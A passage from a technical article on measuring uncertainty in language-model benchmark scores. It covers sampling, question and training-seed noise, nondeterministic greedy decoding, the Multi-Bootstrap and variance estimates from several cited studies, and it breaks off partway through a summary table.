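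Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging ten divides the standard deviation by √10, which reduces 4 points to 1.3. The published AIME'24 results for the models they surveyed used between 1 and 64 answers per problem. They also report that the gains claimed for several methods of further training a 1.5-billion-parameter model fall within the range of the original model's scores on single runs. Luck could easily explain such a gain if it comes from one run. An average of 32 runs, which some of the developers used, varies 5.7 times less, so a gain within the single-run range could still be real.

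A fixed-question standard error from reruns on a single set-up also misses differences between set-ups. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Available memory can affect scores on coding tasks, where a model may fail because its program runs out of memory. In an Anthropic engineering article, scores on 227 SWE-bench problems with 10 samples each rose with the available memory, though only by 1.54 points.

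### Why a few reruns give a poor estimate

The standard deviation of the scores from five complete runs is an imprecise estimate of the noise in one run's score. Wang shows this by simulating 100 questions with five answers each, where every answer is a fair coin toss. The true standard deviation of one run's score is 5 points. One estimator takes the variance of the five run scores. The other averages the variance of the five answers to each question over the 100 questions, then divides by 100.

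Both estimators are correct on average, but over 10,000 simulated datasets, the variance of the estimator based on five run scores was about 500 times that of the question-level estimator. This factor describes how much the estimates of the noise vary; the benchmark score is equally noisy in both cases. After conversion to standard deviations, 95% of the estimates from five run scores would fall between about 1.7 and 8.3 points, and 95% of the question-level estimates between about 4.8 and 5.2.

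The question-level estimator is better because the model answers each question independently, which makes the grouping of answers into runs arbitrary. Shuffling the five answers within each question would produce five new run scores, just as valid as the originals but possibly much closer together or further apart, without changing the question-level estimate.

Wang's estimator is MS_within in a different form. The accompanying estimate of question noise needs a correction, because the variance of the question averages also contains σ_e²/K. With five samples per question in the running example, the uncorrected estimate would be 40% too large, and adding questions would not reduce the error. On MATH500, also with five samples per question, Wang found that omitting the correction caused an error of about 70% in the question variance of the difference between two models, even with 2,000 resampled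 questions.

The question-level estimator fails when something shifts many answers in a run together, as a change of hardware or a new training seed can, because it misses these shared shifts. The standard deviation of the run scores includes them, so both are worth calculating when many runs are available. If the run scores vary clearly more than the question-level estimate predicts, something other than independent sampling probably differed between the runs.

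### Greedy decoding does not remove the noise

At temperature 0, also called *greedy decoding*, the answers should in principle never change and the fixed-question standard error should be zero.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *PHANTOM GAINS* while checking claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. They had Qwen3-8B answer 200 MATH-500 problems twice with greedy decoding, without changing the model in between. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so 7.5% of the verdicts changed. In three runs of this test, the figures were 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5%.

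With two answers per question, MS_within is half the share of verdicts that changed, or 0.0375 here. The standard error of one greedy score on these 200 problems is therefore about 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 points for one ordinary sample per question in the running example.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how server load can change a model's output. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which a user cannot control, affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

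The company demonstrated this with the test mentioned earlier, in which 1,000 answers at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

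Xu and colleagues tested the same explanation on graded answers. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes. Sending requests one at a time reduced this to 4. The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same server or from lower-level causes in the system.

Full determinism is possible, but it slows the server. In a Thinking Machines speed test, a job that normally takes 26 seconds took 42 with the deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own server software. That software can also reproduce answers at higher temperatures from a fixed seed.

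An exactly repeatable score can still depend on luck. Wang calls fixing the seed or lowering the temperature brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Even a small change to the model can change which word it outputs when two are almost equally likely. Comparing two versions of a model therefore still requires an estimate of sampling noise, even if each version gives the same score every time.

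Taking many samples works well for estimating an average score but less well for counting the problems a model can solve at all. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the unchanged model twice with 128 samples per problem, it failed every time on 25 AIME problems in the first evaluation but solved 7 of them in the second, each with one correct answer in 128. Ye notes that repeated sampling gives only a useful lower bound on the share of problems with a non-zero chance of success, since a model that has always failed on a problem may still have a small chance of solving it.

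### The objection from 50 and 52 correct answers

Wang objects that an error bar based on reruns can be zero even when the evidence for a difference is very weak. In his example, two models get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and never change their answers. Every rerun reproduces the 2-point gap, so the fixed-question standard error of the difference is zero. But two models guessing independently would differ by at least two questions on about four out of five such benchmarks. Another 100 questions could easily put the first model ahead.

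He makes the same objection to *training curves*, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. Every point on a curve is scored on the same questions. If one model's curve stays above another's, the gap persists on those questions, but the curves can't be used to tell how much it depends on which questions were chosen.

Wang accepts treating the questions as fixed in special cases, such as the driving test. Ye also accepts it for comparing two models on the same benchmark, but says that broader questions, such as whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, usually concern a larger population. In the example, the second model certainly did better on these 100 questions, but there is almost no evidence that it is better at true-or-false questions in general. Wang's objection holds for most uses of benchmarks because they are about general ability.

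Wang argues that once models regularly solve some of the tasks in a small benchmark, the benchmark has to meet the ordinary statistical standard. One possible defence of small benchmarks is that a model cannot solve very hard tasks by guessing, and Wang agrees that solving one important open problem would be impressive without further samples.

### What developers' error bars cover

The table gives the size of one standard error, or one standard deviation where stated, for common calculations in the running example.

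| Calculation | Noise it covers | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ten run scores | sampling noise in one run | 2.9 |
| The same, divided by √10 | sampling noise in the ten-run average | 0.9 |
| Bootstrap within problems | sampling noise in the ten-run average | 0.9 |
| Bootstrap over problems, keeping each problem's answers together | question noise and sampling noise | 2.2 |
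| √(p(1 − p)/N), with one answer per question | question noise and sampling noise | 3.5 |

Anthropic's label "bootstrap sampling within problems" describes the third row, if taken literally. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that readers can't tell from the label whether the bar shows a standard error or a confidence interval, or the level of the interval if it is one. In the running example, the bar could extend either 0.9 or 1.8 points to each side of the score.

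A bootstrap within questions underestimates the standard error when K, the number of samples per question, is small, because it redraws from the K answers already collected. The estimate is 5% too low with ten samples, 29% too low with two, and zero with one.

Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends the fourth row, with three or five runs per question if the budget allows. The last row is the usual choice when there is only one answer per question. Wang reports that Meta used intervals of this type for Llama 3, extending about 7 points either side of the score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. He considers the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, incorrect because they cover only sampling noise. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so if their difficulty varied as much as in the running example,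 question noise alone would add a standard error of at least 2.9 points.

Other developers vary in how they label their error bars. According to Arawjo, Scale AI gives a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard calls only a "range", and Epoch AI identifies its bars as standard errors in just two views of its data. Google DeepMind reports accuracy with standard errors for a mathematics system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was the only one Arawjo found that used clearly labelled 95% confidence intervals. Even with a label such as "standard error" or "95% confidence interval", a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the calculation redrew questions or only answers.

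## Treating the training run as the unit: error bars from several seeds

The error bars described so far apply to a model that has already been trained. A claim that a dataset, method or extra training step produces better models is about every model the recipe could produce, and one trained model is a single observation from that set. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", the particular model tested, from the "procedure" that made it. The procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing initial weights and the loss function.

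A measure of gender bias illustrates the problem. A researcher measures 0.35 in one model and 0.25 after applying a correction to it. The researcher then trains a new model with the correction in place from the start and measures 0.30. The 0.05 difference may mean that the correction works less well when applied from the start, or it may be variation that a new training run could produce even with the same method.

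When a company is choosing between two released models, σ_T does not belong in its error bar, because the company is comparing those exact models, including whatever luck went into their training. The standard error clustered by question is enough. A team claiming that a fine-tuning step improves one named base model needs to repeat only the fine-tuning, because the base model is part of the recipe. To claim that the step improves base models in general, the team needs to test it on several of them.

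### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, an early language model, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. To analyse such a collection they propose the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which resamples training runs and test questions together. The data form a table with one row for each of the N questions and one column for each of the R runs. The algorithm has four steps:

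1. Draw R runs at random, with replacement.
2. Draw N questions at random, with replacement, and use the same drawn questions for every drawn run.
3. Average the marks in the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat the first three steps, 1,000 times in their experiments.

As in the bootstrap over questions, the spread of the simulated averages gives the standard error and the interval. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the procedure averages over those versions inside each cell and does not resample them. It can average over the K samples for a question in the same way.

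Leaving out either kind of resampling can change the conclusion, as their study of gender bias shows. The models decided which person a pronoun referred to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between a model's leanings and the real share of women and men in each occupation. One group of 25 models received 50,000 extra training steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns and averaged 0.256, while a second group of 25 trained on such text from the start and averaged 0.192. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference, and a result is commonly called significant when it is below 0.05. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The p-value of 0.005 applies to a claim about these 60 occupations, but it is far too small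 for a claim about occupations in general.

The mathematical guarantee behind the method holds for large numbers of runs and questions. With only a few runs, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between runs, giving (R − 1)/R of the true value for R runs. The corresponding standard error is 18% too low with three runs and zero with one. The bootstrap also overestimates the noise within cells, counting it two to three times, because drawing rows and columns separately duplicates cells. This has little effect with many runs or many samples per question, but it can widen the interval noticeably with a handful of runs and one answer per question.

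### Runs that share a starting point

Each of the 25 models with extra training steps continued from one of the 25 original models, so the Multi-Bootstrap draws the models in pairs. Whenever it selects an original model, it also selects the model that continued from it, and it averages the differences within the pairs.

Pairing helps because partners share much of the random variation between runs. If c is the correlation between the run effects of partners and both groups have the same σ_T, the difference within a pair has a training-run variance of 2σ_T²(1 − c), compared with 2σ_T² without pairing. In the gender bias study, scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 for the original models and from about 0.0 to 0.4 for the treated models. The ranges overlap, but most of the individual models improved. The average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001.

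When the two recipes have separate runs, the Multi-Bootstrap draws runs independently for each recipe but uses the same questions for both. This assumes that c is zero, which is conservative unless the correlation is negative, and Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect a negative correlation. Giving two recipes the same seed number does not necessarily correlate their runs, because the same random numbers may set different weights.

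When the comparison is with one published model whose training nobody can repeat, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the new recipe and reporting where the published score falls relative to it. They advise caution in interpreting the result, because one model is not enough to estimate how much scores vary between training runs of the same recipe.

### Separating training-run noise from evaluation noise

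The Multi-Bootstrap gives a total error, but a team planning its next experiment also needs to know σ_T. If all runs answer the same questions, the difficulty Q_i moves every score equally and cancels out of the differences between runs. The variance of the run scores on a fixed benchmark is therefore

σ_T² + σ_I²/N + σ_e²/(NK),

where σ_I² is Var(I). The second term comes from runs that happen to suit these particular questions, and the third from the random choice of answers. Only σ_T² would remain on an endlessly long benchmark.

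An analyst can estimate the last two terms together. Let ȳ_ri be the average mark of run r on question i, ȳ_r the score of run r, ȳ_i the average for question i over all runs, and ȳ the overall average. Taking away the general level of the run and the difficulty of the question leaves

d_ri = ȳ_ri − ȳ_r − ȳ_i + ȳ.

The variance of these remainders is

V = [1/((R − 1)(N − 1))] Σ_r Σ_i d_ri²,

which on average equals σ_I² + σ_e²/K. If s_R² is the sample variance of the R run scores, then

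σ̂_T² = s_R² − V/N.

The formula works even with one sample per question, although you then cannot tell from V how much of the noise is σ_I² and how much is σ_e². The estimate of σ_T² can be negative when σ_T is small or there are few runs. In that case the data do not show training-run noise, but they do not rule it out.

The subtraction can change the result a great deal. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the variance between runs on the whole population of test cases by subtracting the variance that a finite test set would produce by itself from the observed variance. For networks trained to convergence, the estimate was one-twentieth of the variance on the test set, so the raw standard deviation would have overstated σ_T by a factor of about 4.5.

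In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtract only the sampling term from the variance between seeds. They fine-tuned models on competition mathematics and scored them on 120 problems with four samples each. Scores from different seeds had a standard deviation of 1.42 points. Sampling noise alone, calculated from the stored answers, would give a standard deviation of 1.32 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which they attribute to training. The remaining variance still includes σ_I²/N, so σ_T is probably smaller.

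In the running example, suppose the team trains the control three times, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and σ_I² is 1/60, a fifth of the variance between questions for a single model. Then σ_I²/N and σ_e²/(NK) are each 1/12,000, or 0.83 squared points. The estimate of σ_T² is 4 − 1.67 = 2.33 squared points, so σ_T is about 1.5 points.

In this example, the squared standard error of one finished model on new questions is 5 squared points. Adding σ_T² gives 7.33, so the standard error for one run of the recipe is 2.7 points. Adding the raw variance of 4 instead would give 3.0 points, which is too large because the two terms that should have been subtracted from the 4 are already included in the 5.

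For the average of R runs, the calculation is simpler:

SE² = s_R²/R + σ̂_Q²/N.

Here s_R² needs no correction, because the average contains all three kinds of noise. But the question variance does, which gives σ̂_Q² = s_Q² − V/R, where s_Q² is the sample variance of the N question averages ȳ_i. More runs shrink the first part of SE² but leave the second unchanged, so even a hundred runs on 200 questions cannot give a precise estimate of how the recipe does on other questions.

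### Why a training seed moves many questions together

The question-level estimator of sampling noise relies on the model answering each question independently. Wang explains in an appendix that the estimator fails for training seeds because a seed fixes the weights, and the same weights answer every question. If training happened to go badly, the model is likely to do worse on many questions at once.

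If someone applies the estimator anyway, the variance between runs on one question, σ_T² + σ_I² + σ_e²/K, is divided by N. The training part becomes σ_T²/N, which is 200 times too small for a benchmark of 200 questions. The result would be correct if the team trained a fresh model for each question, because good and bad runs would then average out over the benchmark. They do not average out in an ordinary evaluation, so the number of runs limits what anyone can learn about σ_T, however many questions there are.

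Wang also objects to using the spread between training seeds as the standard for significance. He compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed, using a test based on question-level differences. If the seed had no real effect, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More pairs differed than expected on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. A seed can even make training fail completely, which would produce a highly significant difference.

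The objection is sound against an error bar that includes only seed variation. On a benchmark like HellaSwag, such a bar could be much too short because it leaves out the variation from the choice of questions. Even so, the result on Natural Questions is a reason to repeat training. A significant difference between two models trained with the same recipe is a correct finding about those two models, but a researcher who had trained one of them on a new dataset would have mistaken the effect of the seed for an effect of the dataset.

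### How little a few runs reveal

If run scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then (R − 1)s_R²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. *Degrees of freedom* are the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate of spread. This distribution gives a confidence interval for σ.

| Training runs | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | t quantile for a 95% interval | Actual coverage with 1.96 |
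|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 31.9 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 | 2.06 | 94% |

With three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. For the team that measured 2 points from three controls, that range is about 1.0 to 12.6 points. After subtracting the evaluation noise, σ_T could be anything from zero to about 12.5 points. Three similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a recipe is stable.

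The uncertainty in the estimated spread also affects the interval for the average score. The factor of 1.96 assumes a standard error that is known or estimated from plenty of data. With few runs, the correct multiplier comes from the *t distribution*, which has heavier tails to allow for the chance that the runs happened to land close together. On fixed questions, the interval is

ȳ ± t × s_R/√R.

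For the three controls, this gives 5.0 points on each side of the average, compared with 2.3 if the team uses 1.96. If the interval also covers question noise, the right multiplier is between the two, because a few hundred questions are enough to estimate their part of the variance quite well.

Chen and colleagues use t intervals over seeds, and one of their results shows that a three-seed finding may not hold with more seeds. They compared two ways of arranging the same training data, scoring each by the sum of two accuracies. With three seeds, the difference was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 2.9. After they extended the experiment to eight seeds, the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.5.

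### What a new seed leaves unchanged

Changing the seed varies only the random choices in the training program. The training data, learning rate, length of training and code usually stay the same, so σ_T measured over seeds applies only to that one training setup. Wang lists the seed, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the number of training steps as training choices that add noise to a score. If a claim is meant to hold for other reasonable settings, those settings need to vary between runs too.

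Varying only the seed does not capture the effect of changes in training data or settings. Sellam and colleagues compared the original BERT with their 25 models on ten benchmarks. They could not get its exact training data and had changed a few settings. The original beat all 25 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, and did worse than them on SQuAD, which asks questions about passages. If the original were a 26th draw from the same recipe, it would fall outside the range of the others on fewer than one of the ten benchmarks on average. This suggests that the differences in set-up mattered, though they allow that randomness may explain part of the gap.

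Chen and colleagues repeated whole experiments as well as single runs. In one experiment, half the training data gave answers as numerals and the other half as words. They measured how the arrangement of the two halves affected accuracy on answers in one of these forms, then rebuilt the dataset twice, each time with a different random split. The effects in the three versions were −9.9, −12.6 and −8.3 points, so the conclusion did not depend on one particular split.

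A second experiment repeated less well. It tested whether learning algebra before combinatorics gave a different result from the reverse order, averaging three seeds in each repetition. The effect was −6.2 points the first time, then +1.0, then −1.5. The standard deviation across the three repetitions, 3.6 points, is larger than expected from seed noise. The paper says in one place that seed noise explains a fifth of the variance and in another that it explains a quarter.

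This is weak evidence for a source of noise beyond the seed. With only three repetitions, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation starts at 1.9 points, almost exactly what the paper's allowance for seed noise implies. Chen and colleagues also point out that they first repeated this pair of skills because its result had failed to replicate, which biases the estimate upwards. The median standard deviation for the other five pairs was 0.8 points, although each had only two repetitions.

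### Using the last checkpoints when retraining costs too much

Training each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and current models are far larger. For most developers of large models, even a second full training run is not feasible.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a substitute that requires no further training. Developers routinely save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, while it trains. The method scores the last n checkpoints m_1 to m_n of a single run on a benchmark and divides their standard deviation by their average m̄:

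noise = √[Σ_i (m_i − m̄)²/(n − 1)] / m̄.

To test this, they trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. For each benchmark, they compared the spread in scores between runs with the spread over the last checkpoints. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights (an R² of 0.82) and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more late in training therefore usually vary more between runs.

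This high correlation does not make the checkpoint spread an estimate of σ_T. A constant factor does not change a correlation, so R² would be the same if the spread between runs were three times the checkpoint spread on every benchmark. Benchmark size may also explain part of the correlation. On a benchmark with few questions, σ_I²/N and σ_e²/(NK) are large and add noise to both spreads, so the two could be correlated even if σ_T were zero on every benchmark.

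The more basic problem is that all late checkpoints come from the same run and share most of its random variation. If a run settled 3 points below the recipe's average, its last 20 checkpoints would all be about 3 points low, and their spread wouldn't show this. The spread may also shrink for reasons unrelated to the seed. Many recipes lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which makes successive checkpoints nearly identical even when separate runs end far apart. The test also covered only pretraining, with models of one size. A short fine-tuning run, like those that produced the 7.7-point gap between Greek models, may have few late checkpoints to compare.

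Heineman and colleagues use the measure mainly to find benchmarks that are useful for decisions during development, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports using the measure as an error bar. They also average scores over the last checkpoints, which requires only extra evaluation. One test used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging checkpoints for both the small and the large models raised the share of correct predictions on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging smooths out fluctuations late in a run but doesn't change T_r, and estimating the size of T_r requires another training run.

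## How large training-run noise is beside the other two sources

Published estimates of the spread between training runs range from a few tenths of a point to more than 4 points. Papers disagree on whether this spread is larger or smaller than question noise, partly because they compare different quantities. The standard deviation between runs should be compared with the standard error over questions. Some papers instead compare it with the half-width or full width of a 95% confidence interval, which overstates question noise by a factor of about two or four, respectively.

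### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

The largest estimate comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos. They fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token, on roughly 60,000 Greek reasoning examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training seed set the starting values of some of these matrices and the order of the examples. Each finished model gave one greedy answer to each of 1,000 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic.

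| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the three averages is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare the spread with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a benchmark of this size and call training variance roughly twice as large. The 3.4 is probably half the width of a 95% interval, because the standard error of a proportion measured on 1,000 independent questions cannot exceed 1.6 points. The standard error would then be about 1.7 points, and the spread between runs about 2.5 times as large. Some of that spread comes from having only 1,000 questions, but even if that part were the full 1.7 points, σ_T would still be about 4 after subtracting it.

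Unstable greedy decoding cannot explain the gap either. If verdicts flipped between greedy passes as often as Xu and colleagues found on MATH-500, the resulting standard error for 1,000 questions would be only about 0.6 points.

With only three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, assuming run scores are normally distributed. But two of the scores are 0.2 points apart and the third is more than 7 points lower, which looks more like two ordinary runs and one failure than three draws from a normal distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the scores this way and estimate that roughly one run in three fails, though one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If failures are rare, most pairs of runs will differ by much less than 4.4 points and a few will differ by much more.

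The failure was also mostly limited to one class of logic question. The logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and the logic score averages the success rates for the three classes. The 67-point fall on "true" items described earlier, with the other two classes staying near 15% and 69%, would take the logic score from 56 to 34, close to the scores for seeds 42 and 43. If the three subjects count equally in the overall average, as they appear to, this one class accounts for about 7.5 points, the whole gap between those runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the fall to the model answering "unknown" where it used to answer "true", rather than to a loss of reasoning ability.

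All three models reasoned in Greek throughout. Their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, which vary by 7%, about as much as the scores, which vary by 6%. This variation in length is small only compared with the effect of fine-tuning, which shortened the median from about 1,000 words to about 150.

### Small differences when each question gets several samples

Chen and colleagues found much less variation on competition mathematics. They fine-tuned all the weights of base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and took four samples per problem. The split described earlier (1.32 points from sampling and about 0.5 from training) comes from pooling 379 combinations of experiment, training arrangement and test subject, each with at least three training seeds. Sampling accounts for 86% of the variance between runs.

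They use this split to calculate how the noise of a single run would fall if they took more samples per problem.

| Samples per problem | Standard deviation of a single run's score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.71 |
| no limit | 0.53 |

The two parts would be equal at about 25 samples. Below that number, a team that wants steadier scores on these problems has good reason to draw extra samples, since they take minutes and another training run takes hours.

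The small estimate for training noise is an average over many settings, so a few unstable ones could go unnoticed. It also depends on the pooled estimate. For its significance tests, the paper uses a more cautious figure of 2.34 points for a single run. If that figure were right and sampling noise were still 1.32 points, training would contribute 1.9 points, more than sampling.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, varied both kinds of seed. Their method samples 32 solutions per problem, finds the majority answer, and trains the model to imitate what it would write after seeing a solution that reaches that answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using LoRA for one pass over the problems, which took about a dozen updates for the 83 AMC problems. They trained on the test problems, without the correct answers, and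 scored 32 samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

Three training runs on AMC scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8. The paper gives their standard deviation as 0.3, which comes from dividing by the number of runs, R; dividing by R − 1 gives 0.4. Changing only the sampling seed on one of the trained models gave a standard deviation of 0.2. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, four training runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and three evaluations of one trained model had a standard deviation of 1.2. Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance across training runs leaves a standard deviation from training of about 0.3 points on AMC and 1.1 on AIME. With so few repetitions, both estimates are compatible with zero.

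Question noise is far larger than training-run noise on these benchmarks. The paper sorts the 83 AMC problems into five groups by how often the untrained model solved them. After training, success rates in these groups ranged from 2.5% to 98.1%. The differences between groups alone imply a standard error of at least 3.5 points for a claim about similar problems, about nine times the spread between training runs.

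### Disagreement about which problems are hard

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues study how much of the apparent difference between training runs is sampling noise, looking at a set of prompts instead of a score. Earlier work had identified problems that a model seemed unable to learn through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Chakma and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five training seeds, and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its samples.

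Agreement between two sets of hard problems is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 samples per problem, agreement averaged 0.751 over the ten pairs of training seeds and was only slightly higher, at 0.798, between two evaluations of the same model. Disagreement was therefore 0.249 between runs and 0.202 within one model, so resampling an unchanged model produced 81% as much disagreement as changing the training seed. With 128 samples per problem, the figure was 74%, based on a single pair of runs.

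When two training runs produce different lists of solved and unsolved problems, most of the mismatches are likely to come from sampling. With 128 samples per problem, two evaluations of the same model still disagreed on 12% of the combined set. Chakma and colleagues project that cutting this to 10% would take about 242 samples per problem.

The 81% figure does not apply to benchmark scores. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, the success rate measured from 32 samples has a standard error of 5.3 points. The average over all 1,023 problems has a standard error from sampling of at most 0.3 points. If a training run raised every success rate by 2 points, the change would be hard to detect on any one problem, but the average would rise by at least seven standard errors.

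### Twelve runs in Romanized Nepali

In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to write Nepali in Latin script. They trained each model on 9,000 examples with three seeds. The test had 1,000 items, with one greedy answer to each. The main score, chrF++, measures the overlap in short character and word sequences between the output and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

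For the three smaller models, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points. Pant and colleagues call this the same size as the variation from the choice of test items, for which they give 95% intervals with full widths of 1.7 to 2.0 points. Those widths correspond to standard errors of only 0.43 to 0.51 points. Pooled across all four models, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.77 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.5 if the true value is the same for each model. Training-run noise was therefore about 1.6 times as large as the noise from the choice of test items.

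Almost all of this spread comes from differences in the models' overall performance. Based on the paper's item-by-item comparison of two of the models, run-specific effects on single items could contribute at most about 0.25 points per run, which leaves a σ_T of about 0.7. There was no evaluation noise in the one case checked, where re-evaluating a model with newer software reproduced all 1,000 outputs.

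The estimate leaves out a failed run of a 3-billion-parameter model, in which the validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps before recovering. Pant and colleagues disclose that they excluded it under a rule they wrote after seeing its test scores. The exclusion makes sense for a developer who would notice such a jump and start again, but it understates how much the recipe varies when nobody intervenes. The failed run also had the same seed, 42, as a run that finished normally, so repeating a seed does not guarantee the same model. Differences in software versions or hardware numerics may have contributed to the different outcomes.

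### Ten pretraining runs and fourteen benchmarks

The fullest measurements for pretraining come from an older paper, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, calculated the standard deviation across the ten runs at each checkpoint, and averaged the results. Because the data order was the same in every run, these figures probably understate the variation between runs in which every random choice is new.

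Across 14 tests, the spread between seeds ranged from 0.21 points on HellaSwag to 2.15 on COPA, which has 100 questions. Madaan and colleagues write that this spread is generally well below the 95% interval. But their interval column gives half-widths, and dividing those by 1.96 gives the standard error over questions. The spread between seeds is larger than that standard error on five tests and smaller on nine.

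| Test | Questions | Standard error over questions | Spread between seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| ARC-C | 1,165 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
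| HumanEval | 164 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Cloze | 14,042 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| COPA | 100 | 4.23 | 2.15 | 0.5 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

If seeds affected each question independently, the spread between runs could not exceed the standard error over questions, apart from estimation error. The ratio is above 1 on the first five tests, so a new seed must move many questions in the same direction. Subtracting the most that independent effects could contribute leaves a σ_T of at least about 0.2 to 0.7 points on these tests. A ratio below 1 is consistent with a σ_T of zero but doesn't prove it.

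The same table helps explain why Wang found that significant differences between training seeds were more common than expected on Natural Questions and less common on HellaSwag. His test assumes that the seed affects each question independently. On Natural Questions the ratio is above 1, so the shift shared across questions should produce too many significant pairs.

On HellaSwag, the ten final models' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. If training noise affected each question independently, a spread that small would mean that one run was right and the other wrong on about 3% of the questions for a typical pair, or up to 9% given the uncertainty in estimating the spread from ten runs. If real pairs differ on more questions than that, one run's gains on some questions must be largely offset by losses on others, and the test will find too few significant pairs. This explanation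 fits both results, though the models in the two studies may differ in ways that matter.

### The measurements side by side

The table collects the fine-tuning results with a selection from pretraining. All figures are in points except those in the last row.

| Study and test | Questions × samples | Runs per recipe | Question noise | Sampling noise | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
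| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 1,000 × 1, greedy | 3 | about 1.7 | not measured | 4.4 |
| Pant and colleagues, chrF++ | 1,000 × 1, greedy | 3 | 0.4–0.5 | 0 in one check | 0.6–1.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | 120 × 4 | 3 or more | at most 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
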